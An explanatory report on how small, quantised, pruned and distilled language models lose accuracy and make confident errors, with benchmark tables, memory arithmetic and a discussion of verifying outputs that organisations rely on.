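# Confident errors in small and compressed language models, and how organisations verify outputs they rely on

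## Small models, compressed models and the errors at issue

A language model is a program that answers a question or an instruction by continuing the text one fragment at a time. The best-known models run in large data centres and are used over the internet. Small language models, and compressed copies of larger ones, can run on a single graphics card or a laptop. Organisations choose them because they are cheap and quick, and because confidential documents can stay in the building. Like all language models, they make mistakes, and their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones. Anyone who relies on the output for a payment, a court filing or a published figure therefore cannot find the mistakes by judging how well the text reads.

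Evidence on the subject comes from two sources that rarely overlap. Researchers measure how size and compression affect accuracy, mostly on test questions with known answers. Courts, regulators and auditors deal with errors in real work, where the tool was usually an ordinary chatbot, not a compressed model. Applying a finding from one source to the other therefore requires justification.

### Parameters, tokens and reasoning traces

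A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. An "8B" model has 8 billion of them. After training they stay fixed, and the file that holds them is, for practical purposes, the model. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the computer runs the text so far through the weights, layer by layer. The intermediate values it calculates are called activations. The computer then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

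There is no agreed size limit for a "small" model. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) sets it at about 30 billion parameters, but also includes larger models that need similar resources to run once compressed. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* goes up to 40 billion. From here on, "small model" means one with up to roughly 15 billion parameters, which fits on one graphics card or a laptop. Parameter count is harder to interpret for newer designs, because many use only some of their parameters for each token. The memory they need depends on the total number of parameters, while their speed depends mostly on how many are active.

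Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. Sui, Chuang and colleagues (2025) report in their survey *Stop Overthinking* that these steps raise accuracy on mathematics and programming but take more time and tokens. Some reasoning models, especially smaller ones, generate thousands of tokens for a question like "what is 2 plus 3", and in worse cases the extra steps introduce errors that a shorter answer would have avoided.

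A trace also records only part of the computation. Inkling 2 Mini, a 26.4-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, passes each token through its middle layers three times, so more of the computation happens before any text appears. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a Russian-language report on the technology site iXBT, the company found that extra passes in a research version shortened the traces, though it judged them still readable.

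### Compression and the memory arithmetic

The full-precision model, the original before compression, usually stores each parameter in 16 bits. A byte is eight bits, so the memory for the weights in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions, times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The weights of an 8B model therefore take up 8 × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 GB at 16 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
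|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 15 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | 7.5 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |

Real file sizes are close to the calculated ones. Srivastava and colleagues list an uncompressed 8B Llama model at 15 GB on disk and about 31 GB of graphics memory when running. The second figure is close to what the same weights would fill at 32 bits each, so file size alone does not determine how much memory the hardware needs. Running a model also takes memory for activations and the text being processed. Inkling 2 Mini's weights take about 20 GB, or roughly 6 bits per parameter, and its maker specifies a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory.

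Quantisation means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can encode only 16 different values, so a typical method divides the weights into groups, picks a step size for each group and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2, and the computer later reads it back as 0.2. The step sizes must be stored too, so a real 4-bit file is slightly larger than the table shows. Researchers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 for 8 bits for both. Each rounding error is tiny, but a model can contain billions of them. Their combined effect on its answers has to be measured, and the losses range from negligible to severe.

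Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers from a trained model. The mildest form only sets weights to zero, and zeros take up as much room as other numbers unless the file format skips them. In Srivastava and colleagues' table, the 8B Llama still occupies 15 GB after "2of4" pruning, which zeroes two of every four weights.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. The smaller model has its own weights rather than a compressed copy of the larger model's. The Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to train a family of models ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These methods can be combined, so a laptop user may well be running a distilled model that someone else has quantised.

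### Why organisations run them

Srivastava and colleagues give the usual reasons for using small models: lower running costs, shorter waits, and local operation, which reduces the exposure of data. A hospital, law firm or bank that runs a model on its own machine doesn't have to send its prompts to a cloud service, and the model keeps working without a connection. Price also matters when the model runs on the maker's servers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta priced its Muse Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens and built it for repetitive tasks, with a larger model doing the planning.

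Two examples from November 2026 show language models running locally on laptops. Thinking Machines demonstrated Inkling 2 Mini on a MacBook Pro with no internet connection, where it produced a working flight simulator in a few minutes. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) describes running three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 from a file on disk, on a laptop with 36 GB of memory, with no account or per-token charge. The first was a demonstration by the model's maker and the second was one person's test, so neither involved an organisation relying on such a model in its daily work.

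Lasn's results are still useful because he wrote down the right answer to each of 138 checks before any model saw the question. The smallest of the three models, E4B, passed all 14 checks on calling software tools and extracted 40 of 40 data fields correctly. On arithmetic and logic it got 7 of 12, or 9 when it wrote a reasoning trace first. On regular expressions (patterns for searching text) it got 2 of 6, or 3 with a trace. But the largest model, with 26 billion parameters, wrote 10 working functions out of 10 without a trace and only 5 with one. These are small samples, but someone who tested only E4B's tool calls and data extraction would have greatly overestimated its arithmetic.

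### What small models can do at the end of 2026

Small models have improved so much since 2023 that impressions formed then are out of date. In figures collected by the research institute Epoch AI, Mistral 7B (October 2023) scored 18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 61 per cent in May 2025, about twice the score of GPT-4 in June 2023. Using data to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It added that small open models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

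Small models have continued to improve. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5's low reasoning setting on the firm's combined index. By November, K2 Horizon 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 263 on the firm's separate Progress Index, a running estimate of general capability, while Gemma 4 31B scored 254. A 3.7-billion-parameter model scored 242, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*.

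Small models look weaker on harder tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index around long tasks in office work, coding and science, and 60 per cent of the index now uses private test sets or held-out answers. The best model at the launch scored 58, and PYMNTS reported a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. MiniCPM5, which has 15 billion parameters with 2.77 billion active per token, scored 11 (Artificial Analysis, *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters*, 2026). A 30-billion-parameter model from Meta scored 6.

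Scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index depend as much on the edition as on the model. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) noted with astonishment that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 scored 52 on the August edition, one point behind an open model with 753 billion parameters. With the October edition, the gap between the best closed models and the best open models of any size widened from 3 points to 12. Tuning for public benchmarks would produce that pattern, but so would harder tests, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the total scores alone.

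Open models are not necessarily small. Epoch AI finds that the most capable open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, but the open DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and would need about 850 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

Models with the same overall score can also differ in reliability. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 (medium) both scored 42 on the April index. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that rewards correct answers and penalises made-up ones, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 (medium) scored −10. Artificial Analysis links the gap to size, saying that recall of facts benefits from more parameters and that more reasoning effort does not make up for having fewer. MiniCPM5 scored −2 on a revised version of the test, which suggests that the weakness varies a good deal between models, though scores from the two versions are not directly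 comparable.

### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose a company orders twelve software licences. The price list has them at £45 each, with 10 per cent off for ten or more and 20 per cent tax added after the discount. The licences come to £540, or £486 after the discount, and tax of £97.20 brings the total to £583.20. A model given the price list can get the total wrong in quite different ways.

The trace includes an invented fact, that the discount for ten or more is 15 per cent. Every calculation after that is correct, and the total comes out at £550.80.

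In this example of *a faulty reasoning step*, the trace has the right discount but subtracts 45 instead of 54. The remaining steps are sound and lead to £594.00.

*A correct chain with a wrong final answer.* The trace works its way to £583.20, and the answer underneath reads £538.20.

Each fault shows up in a different check: comparing the answer with the price list, with a fresh calculation, or with the last line of the trace. If the software hides the trace, the user sees only a plausible but wrong amount of money.

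The invented discount is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that its sources do not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the material the model received. For example, an article might report that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, while the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the outside world, and checking it against the documents in the prompt may not expose it. The taxonomy also includes logical inconsistencies, but using the word only for false or unsupported statements allows a separate term for bad reasoning steps.

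Cossio relays a mathematical argument that even a better model would make errors. If h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on are all the states that a training procedure can produce, and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are all the possible inputs, then one can define a "correct" function f so that f(sᵢ) always differs from hᵢ(sᵢ). Every state is then wrong on at least one input. The proof is sound, but f is constructed only to make every model on the list wrong. The theorem does not show how often a model fails at a task such as processing invoices, so the case for outside checks rests on measured error rates. The theorem also applies to large and small models alike, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

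### Confidence, abstention and material outputs

Any of the three wrong totals is a confident error if the model gives it without expressing doubt. The term covers both false facts and faulty steps. "£594.00" on its own is a confident error. If the model adds "but I am unsure about the discount", the total is still wrong, but the reader knows what to check. Cossio notes that models often give fabricated content without indicating that it is fabricated. This is partly because of how developers train and score them.

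Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80 per cent confidence, about four in five are correct. The model may state its confidence in the text, or engineers may measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Calibration helps a checker decide which answers to check first, but it does not remove errors. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. A model that abstained on the discount would have left an easily visible gap in the invoice.

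People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. The remedy is verification, which means checking the output against something else, such as a source, a recalculation or a test. Rereading an invoice for tone and layout is not verification, and neither is asking the same model whether it is sure.

Organisations cannot verify everything, so this report uses the term "material output" for an output that someone will rely on for a decision, a filing, advice or a publication. This is a working term that no court or regulator has defined. Accounting has an established concept of materiality, under which a misstatement in financial statements is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the people who use them. An overpayment of £10.80 on software licences would fall far below that threshold in most companies, but the model's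 total is still a material output because someone is about to pay it.

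## How much accuracy small and compressed models lose

Compression saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely or removing some of them. At 8 bits per weight, the compressed model's answers are usually about as good as the original's. This is often true at 4 bits too, but some models lose a third of their correct answers on hard mathematics while their scores on general knowledge barely change. At 3 bits, or with half the weights removed, the losses are often severe. Small models tend to lose more accuracy than large ones, and they start from lower scores.

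### What rounding does to the weights

With b bits per weight, a file can distinguish 2ᵇ values. Uniform quantisation spaces these values evenly between the smallest and the largest weight in a group. The gap between neighbouring values is the step size:

s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 because 16 values have only 15 gaps between them. No weight in the group lies more than half a step from the nearest value, so the largest possible rounding error is s/2. For weights between −1 and 1, the formula gives these errors:

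| Bits | Values | Step size | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Going from 4 bits to 3 slightly more than doubles the largest rounding error. At 2 bits, the only values left are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, so a weight of exactly zero, which had no effect on the output, is rounded to −0.33 or 0.33.

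The step size depends on the range of weights in the group, so a single outlier can make the other weights less precise. Suppose 127 weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and one weight is 1. The range is now 1.1, the 4-bit step is about 0.073, and the 127 ordinary weights are rounded to only four values. Without the outlier, the step would be about 0.013 and all sixteen values would be available for them. Small groups limit the damage because an outlier affects only the weights in its own group. A common group size is 128.

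Rounding every weight to its nearest value ignores how much that weight matters. GPTQ and AWQ, the two most common methods for 4-bit weights, use sample text to estimate this. The sample text is called calibration data, but it is unrelated to the calibration of a model's confidence. GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those not yet rounded to keep each layer's outputs on the sample text as close as possible to the original. If rounding lowers one weight by 0.04, and a neighbouring weight almost always receives the same input, raising the neighbour by 0.04 cancels most of the error. AWQ identifies weights that multiply large activations, since errors there do the most harm. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the activations down by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2, an error of 0.03. If it is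 first multiplied by 4, it becomes 0.92 and rounds to 0.9, which is equivalent to 0.225 after dividing by 4, an error of 0.005. This works as long as the scaling does not widen the group's range.

### Four-bit weights in reasoning models

The formula gives the error in a weight, but measuring the effect on answers requires tests. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that write long reasoning traces. Six were distilled from DeepSeek-R1: four Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and two Llama models of 8 and 70 billion. The seventh, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training favours the attempts that earn a higher reward.

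The five tests vary widely in difficulty. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, MATH-500 mixes easy and hard mathematics, and AIME-120 has 120 problems from an American mathematics competition. GPQA Diamond is a difficult science test, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Liu and colleagues called an average loss of up to 1 point lossless, 1 to 3 points fair, and 3 or more risky. The table gives the averages over all five tests for weights rounded with AWQ.

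| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distil, 1.5B | 48.7 | 47.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen distil, 7B | 63.3 | 62.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama distil, 8B | 59.7 | 56.3 | 46.3 |
| Qwen distil, 14B | 71.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen distil, 32B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| QwQ, 32B | 78.0 | 76.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama distil, 70B | 74.1 | 71.5 | 66.9 |

At 8 bits for both weights and activations (W8A8), the best method for each model stayed within 1 point of the original. With 4-bit weights and AWQ, the method Liu and colleagues recommend, only the 32B Qwen distil loses less than 1 point. The average loss across the seven models is 1.8 points, and the 8B Llama loses 3.4, enough for the "risky" label. With the better of AWQ and GPTQ chosen for each model, three of the seven lose less than 1 point. Liu and colleagues describe 4-bit weights as lossless or nearly so, which is generous by their own standard.

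Differences of a point or so are also hard to tell from chance. The 7B Qwen distil scored 45 on AIME-120 at full precision and 50 after 4-bit GPTQ, though rounding the weights is unlikely to have made the model better at mathematics. Each of the 120 problems is worth 0.83 points, and a score near 50 from a single run has a standard error of roughly 4.6 points. The tests can therefore show that 4-bit losses are usually small in these models, but not that a particular loss is zero.

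At 3 bits, the 1.5B model's score drops by a third, from 48.7 to 32.1, while the 32B Qwen model loses about 3 points. GPTQ does better than AWQ on some models at this setting and much worse on others, such as the 8B Llama, which falls to 32.7 with GPTQ.

An average score also doesn't show which tasks lose the most accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy falls up to four times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. With 3-bit AWQ weights, the 8B Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, drops only from 88.8 to 84.8. On AIME-120, which consists of competition problems, its score falls by more than half, from 34.2 to 15.0.

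The number of bits on a label may refer to the weights alone, or also to the activations and the intermediate results that the model stores from earlier tokens. When Liu and colleagues cut all three to 4 bits, the 1.5B model lost 10.3 points even with the best method, and the 32B Qwen distil lost 2.3. "4-bit" in a file name usually means W4A16 (4-bit weights and 16-bit activations), which loses less accuracy, but it is worth checking.

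### When knowledge survives and mathematics does not

Liu and colleagues studied models specially trained for reasoning. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) concentrated on ordinary instruction-following models and compared quantisation with pruning and distillation. One of its two main models was Llama-3.1-8B. The table covers two of the mathematics tests above and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

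| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 76.8 | 30.2 |
| 8-bit weights and activations, SmoothQuant | 58.8 | 73.1 | 24.0 |
| 4-bit weights, AWQ | 61.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 |
| 4-bit weights, GPTQ | 61.4 | 71.6 | 19.8 |
| Half the weights pruned, SparseGPT | 48.3 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| Half the weights pruned, Wanda | 40.6 | 19.5 | 7.6 |
| Narrower layers, then distillation (Minitron-Width) | 58.0 | 51.6 | 12.4 |
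| Fewer layers, then distillation (Minitron-Depth) | 60.9 | 30.0 | 5.6 |

The 4-bit GPTQ version does as well as the original on MMLU, but on MATH-500 it answers 99 of the 500 questions correctly, compared with 151 for the original. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 16.5 to 23.5 per cent and 26.3 to 34.4 per cent, do not overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Minitron-Depth keeps almost all of the original's MMLU score but loses four-fifths of its MATH-500 score.

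von Rad and colleagues call this pattern a knowledge bias. Part of it comes from the form of the tests. MMLU has four options per question, so pure guessing earns about 25 points, whereas guessing earns almost nothing when a model has to produce its own mathematical answer. After SparseGPT pruning, the model appears to keep 79 per cent of its MMLU score. Subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores brings that down to 64 per cent. It keeps only 28 per cent of its MATH-500 score, so a real difference remains, but a smaller one than the raw figures suggest. For GPTQ and Minitron-Depth, guessing explains almost none of the gap, because their MMLU scores hardly changed.

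Compression can also reduce accuracy more in languages other than English. On a shorter multilingual version of MMLU, the GPTQ model fell from 56.0 to 49.3, although its score on the main English test barely changed. The AWQ model scored 54.2. A firm that works in French or Bengali can therefore learn little about how its compressed model will perform from an English knowledge test.

### Why the two studies disagree about 4 bits

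Two studies used MATH-500 to test an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after GPTQ compressed its weights to 4 bits. Liu and colleagues used a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 89.2%. Von Rad and colleagues used a version without that training, and its accuracy fell from 30.2% to 19.8%.

A plausible reason for the difference is that stronger models have more margin for error. A model that solves nine problems in ten probably solves many of them comfortably, so slightly different weights still lead it to the answer. If a model solves only three in ten, more of its answers are borderline. The distilled Llama's other results partly fit this explanation. With AWQ it lost only 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 1.6 on GSM8K, but 5.8 on AIME-120 and 7.1 on GPQA Diamond, where it was already weaker. However, GPTQ did not lower its AIME-120 score.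 The smaller Llama-3.2-3B also fits the explanation poorly, because it scored only 22.8 on MATH-500 before compression and still scored 20.6 with GPTQ.

Accuracy loss at 4 bits also depends on the model family, but the result for one model doesn't reliably carry over to other sizes in the same family. Qwen-2.5-7B, the other main model in *UNICOMP*, went from 75.6 to 72.6 on MATH-500 with GPTQ, and the confidence intervals overlap. That seems similar to the mild losses Liu and colleagues found. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 fell from 67.4 to 60.8 with GPTQ and to 47.8 with AWQ.

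The two studies also used different settings. Liu and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness and allowed up to 32,768 tokens, while von Rad and colleagues always took the most probable next token and stopped at 8,192. Before any compression, the 8B Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.8 on GSM8K in the first study and 71.0 in the second. That 18-point difference is larger than most of the quantisation losses in either paper. In the second study, Qwen3 32B also scored only 71.7 on GSM8K, well below the 84.5 of Qwen3 4B, which suggests that the second study's settings lowered some reasoning models' scores. Comparing the original and compressed versions of a model within one study is therefore much safer than comparing scores across studies.

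The sample text used to prepare the GPTQ models may explain another part of the gap. Liu and colleagues used mathematical reasoning that the models had written themselves. With this text, the 1.5B model at 3 bits averaged 38.1, compared with 28.3 when prepared with text from Wikipedia. AWQ gained only 1.8 points from the same change. von Rad and colleagues used default sample text for their main results and tried reasoning text only with AWQ. It made little difference to MATH-500 but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from about 80 to 55. A GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-8B prepared on mathematics might therefore do better than 19.8, but neither study tested one.

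Model size makes the picture clearer. On GSM8K, von Rad and colleagues found these scores for the Qwen3 family:

| Qwen3 model | 16 bits | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41.3 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| 1.7B | 69.0 | 67.8 | 49.7 |
| 4B | 84.5 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| 8B | 88.0 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| 14B | 89.3 | 87.5 | 86.7 |

The accuracy difference between two standard compression methods is 18 points for the 1.7B model, less than 4 points for the 4B, 8B and 14B models, and 9 points for the 32B model. The settings seem to have lowered the 32B model's accuracy even before compression.

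Four-bit weights are therefore a sensible default for reasoning models of 7 billion parameters or more on tasks they handle well. Below about 4 billion parameters, or on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, a measurable loss is likely enough that the 4-bit version needs its own test. General-knowledge questions would not reveal this loss. Even a stable average score is limited evidence, because individual answers can change without affecting it.

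### Pruning, and how sample text repairs part of the damage

Pruning half the weights does far more harm than rounding them to 4 bits. When Srivastava and colleagues tested an 8B Llama with two of every four weights set to zero, its GSM8K score fell from 83.5 to 51.9, and its score on sorting lists of numbers fell from 60.1 to 15.9. The GSM8K figure probably overstates the ability of pruned models, because in most cases their developers had retrained them on that dataset after pruning. On science and common-sense questions, pruned models often produced text unrelated to the question.

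Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, trace part of this loss to the sample text. SparseGPT, like GPTQ, works layer by layer. It looks for a set of weights with enough zeros that still gives nearly the same outputs on the sample text, usually a collection of web pages. That suits a model that reads long documents and writes short replies, but a reasoning model reads a short problem, then writes thousands of tokens and processes each in turn. Most of its activations therefore come from its own trace, and pruning on web pages preserves its behaviour on text that it will rarely see.

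Their remedy, Reasoning-Aware Compression (RAC), changes only the sample text. The unpruned model first solves mathematics or programming problems, writing up to 8,192 tokens for each. The software records the activations for both the problems and the model's solutions, and SparseGPT then removes weights while keeping the outputs on all of this text close to the original ones. The method needs no retraining, and pruning runs on a single graphics card. The table shows MATH-500 scores after removing half the weights.

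| Model | Unpruned | Web text | Problems only | Problems and traces (RAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distil, 1.5B | 83.2 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 66.4 |
| Qwen distil, 7B | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| Llama distil, 8B | 86.6 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 96.2 | 56.4 | 47.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 97.2 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |

Pruning with the traces instead of web text recovers more than half of the lost accuracy in every model, and over 90 per cent of it in the 14B Qwen3. The 1.5B Qwen distil and the 8B Llama still end up more than 15 points below their unpruned scores. It helps if the traces are the model's own. When Lucas and colleagues pruned the 7B Qwen distil, it scored 90.0 with its own traces and 87.6 with traces from the 14B version. A better pruning algorithm, ALPS, raised the 8B Qwen3's score from 86.2 to 94.0 with the same kind of sample text.

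The losses are again clearer on hard problems than on easier ones. The unpruned 8B Qwen3 solved 19 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2025. With half its weights removed, it solved 1 after pruning on web text, 9 after pruning on the problems alone and 15 with RAC. These figures are rough because there are only 30 problems, but RAC was again well ahead. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B Qwen distil's score fell from 37.4 to 28.3 even with RAC, and to 9.9 with web text.

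Using reasoning problems as the sample text for pruning also helps ordinary models. Von Rad and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and raised the pruned model's GSM8K score from 36.9 to 55.0. They correctly describe this as a relative improvement of up to 50 per cent, but the score is still below the unpruned model's 76.8.

Pruning half the weights is a poor way to save memory, even after the repair. The 7B Qwen distil lost 3.6 points on MATH-500 with RAC, and its file stays at full size because the usual formats still store the zeros. In Liu and colleagues' separate test, the same model lost 2 points with 4-bit GPTQ, which cut the memory for its weights to roughly a quarter. Pruning can, however, make a model faster. Recent graphics cards can skip the zeros when two of every four weights are zero, and von Rad and colleagues measured about 70 per cent more tokens per second with this pattern.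 It also reduced accuracy the most in their tests, where SparseGPT in this form lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K to 9.3. Zeros scattered without a pattern did less harm but left the speed almost unchanged.

### Training a model for 4 bits

All the methods described so far compress a finished model. In quantisation-aware training, developers include the rounding while the model is still learning. The computer usually keeps a precise copy of every weight. At each training step, it rounds the weights to 4 bits, runs the model with the rounded values, measures the error in the output and corrects the precise copy.

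Rounding interferes with training, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. A small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated slope is zero and the model would learn nothing. The standard method is to ignore the rounding when calculating the slope and apply it only when running the model. Over many steps, the weights adapt to the rounding errors that will be present in use. Developers can train this way from the beginning or only in a last phase, and then release the rounded weights.

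It is risky to use results from models converted to 4 bits after training to judge models trained for 4 bits, or the reverse, even if they share a file format. Liu and colleagues converted finished models to MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, using 4 bits for both weights and activations. Average scores fell from 74.5 to 62.3 for the 32B Qwen distil, from 74.1 to 42.8 for the 70B Llama, and from 63.3 to 2.9 for the 7B Qwen. These models had learned at higher precision, so the results do not predict how a model would perform if its developers had trained it with MXFP4 rounding. Good scores from a model trained for 4 bits are likewise no reason to convert a different model to the same format.

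The loss is also harder to measure in a model trained for 4 bits, because there may be no 16-bit version to compare it with, as there is after a conversion. The only clean test is then to train two copies on the same data, one with rounding and one without, and compare them on hard tasks. In practice, buyers need to know whether the maker's published scores come from the 4-bit weights they will run.

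### What size alone costs

A small model can be weak at multi-step work even if it hasn't been compressed. Srivastava and colleagues compared 72 models, most of them from 2024. The Qwen2.5 models show the effect of size most clearly because they differ in little else. In the sorting test, models sort lists of 8, 16 or 32 random numbers, some including negatives, and only a perfect list counts.

| Qwen2.5 model | GSM8K | Sorting |
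|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| 1.5B | 70.0 | 29.1 |
| 3B | 84.7 | 39.9 |
| 7B | 91.8 | 57.7 |
| 14B | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| 32B | 95.4 | 87.2 |

Between 7B and 32B, scores rise by less than 4 points on the GSM8K word problems and by almost 30 on the sorting test. GSM8K scores are already close to the maximum, so the test can no longer separate these models. It is also an old public test that may have been in their training data, whereas the sorting lists were new. On long lists, the models sometimes left out numbers or added ones that were never in the input, which would be serious in a model that copies figures from invoices.

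The survey includes two further tests of what the GSM8K scores show. The first alters the questions, which lowers the 3B model's score from 84.7 to 68.3 and the 32B model's from 95.4 to 82.7. The second scores how well a model judges worked solutions and finds the faulty step. The 3B model scores 11.0 and the 32B model 55.6, so a 3B model that solves most school maths problems may still be nearly useless for checking someone else's solutions.

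Size explains only part of the difference in accuracy between models. Mistral 7B scored 54.8 on GSM8K, 37 points below Qwen2.5 7B, which has about the same number of parameters. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Qwen's much larger training set, 18 trillion tokens, and its later training stages.

Distillation from a reasoning model can make an even bigger difference. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 to train its smaller models. The 8B Llama among them scored 89.6 on MATH-500 in Liu and colleagues' tests, while the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.2 in *UNICOMP*. The set-ups differ, as the GSM8K results above show, but not enough to explain a gap of 59 points. The Minitron models were also distilled but lost accuracy, because their developers first removed half of the model and then tried to restore what it could do. Knowing only that a model was distilled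 is therefore little guide to its accuracy, which depends on what the student was like before and what it learned from the teacher's outputs.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that distilled reasoning models withstand quantisation better than those trained by reinforcement learning. At 3 bits with AWQ, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME-120 and the distilled 32B Qwen model lost about 10. The order reverses with GPTQ at 4 bits, where QwQ lost 0.1 points on average and the distilled model lost 1.8. These results cover only two models and are too little evidence to guide a purchase.

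Newer small models score higher, but the same pattern appears on harder tests. Lucas and colleagues report that the uncompressed Qwen3 1.7B model scores 90.6 on MATH-500, close to the 14B model's 97.2. On AIME 2025, the 1.7B model solves 10 of 30 problems, while the 8B model solves 19 and the 14B model solves 20.

### A large model at 4 bits or a small one at 16

An organisation usually has a fixed amount of memory, so it has to choose between a large compressed model and a small uncompressed one. Liu and colleagues report averages over five tests that allow a direct comparison. The memory figures below are the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight, and the 4-bit versions use AWQ.

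| Weights | Model and precision | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GB | Qwen distil 1.5B, 16 bits | 48.7 |
| 3.5 GB | Qwen distil 7B, 4 bits | 62.2 |
| 7 GB | Qwen distil 14B, 4 bits | 69.9 |
| 14 GB | Qwen distil 7B, 16 bits | 63.3 |
| 16 GB | Qwen distil 32B, 4 bits | 73.7 |
| 28 GB | Qwen distil 14B, 16 bits | 71.9 |
| 35 GB | Llama distil 70B, 4 bits | 71.5 |

Within the Qwen family, the larger model at 4 bits wins easily. The 14B model at 4 bits beats the 7B model at 16 bits with half the memory. Even 3 bits can be worthwhile at the top end: Liu and colleagues found that the 32B model with 3-bit weights beat the full-precision 7B model by around 17 points on LiveCodeBench, at about 14.5 GB each. (The formula gives 12 GB for the 3-bit file, but the conversion leaves some parts of the model at 16 bits.)

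Srivastava and colleagues reached the same result with non-reasoning models. Qwen2.5 14B with 4-bit weights takes 9.4 GB on disk and scores 94.7 on GSM8K and 69.6 on sorting. The uncompressed 7B model takes 15 GB and scores 91.8 and 57.7. Compression lowered the 14B model's sorting score from 74.6, a 5-point loss that did not show up on GSM8K, but the model still scored well above the 7B model.

The advantage disappears if the larger model comes from a weaker family or the conversion is bad. In the last two rows of the table, a 70B Llama at 4 bits does no better than a 14B Qwen that needs less memory. After a bad conversion to MXFP4, the 32B Qwen averages 62.3, slightly below the uncompressed 7B model, and the 70B Llama averages 42.8, against 59.7 for the uncompressed 8B Llama.

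Pruning and distillation can also make a model smaller, but in von Rad and colleagues' tests the result was less accurate than a 4-bit model. Minitron-Width, which has about half the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, takes 8.5 GB on disk and scores 51.6 on GSM8K. The same Llama with 4-bit AWQ weights takes 5.4 GB and scores 73.3. But Minitron-Width was faster, processing about 69,000 tokens per second on their hardware, compared with about 38,000 for the AWQ version. A 4-bit model still has to do the arithmetic for all its parameters, so a larger model quantised to fit in memory will usually be slower than a model with fewer parameters.

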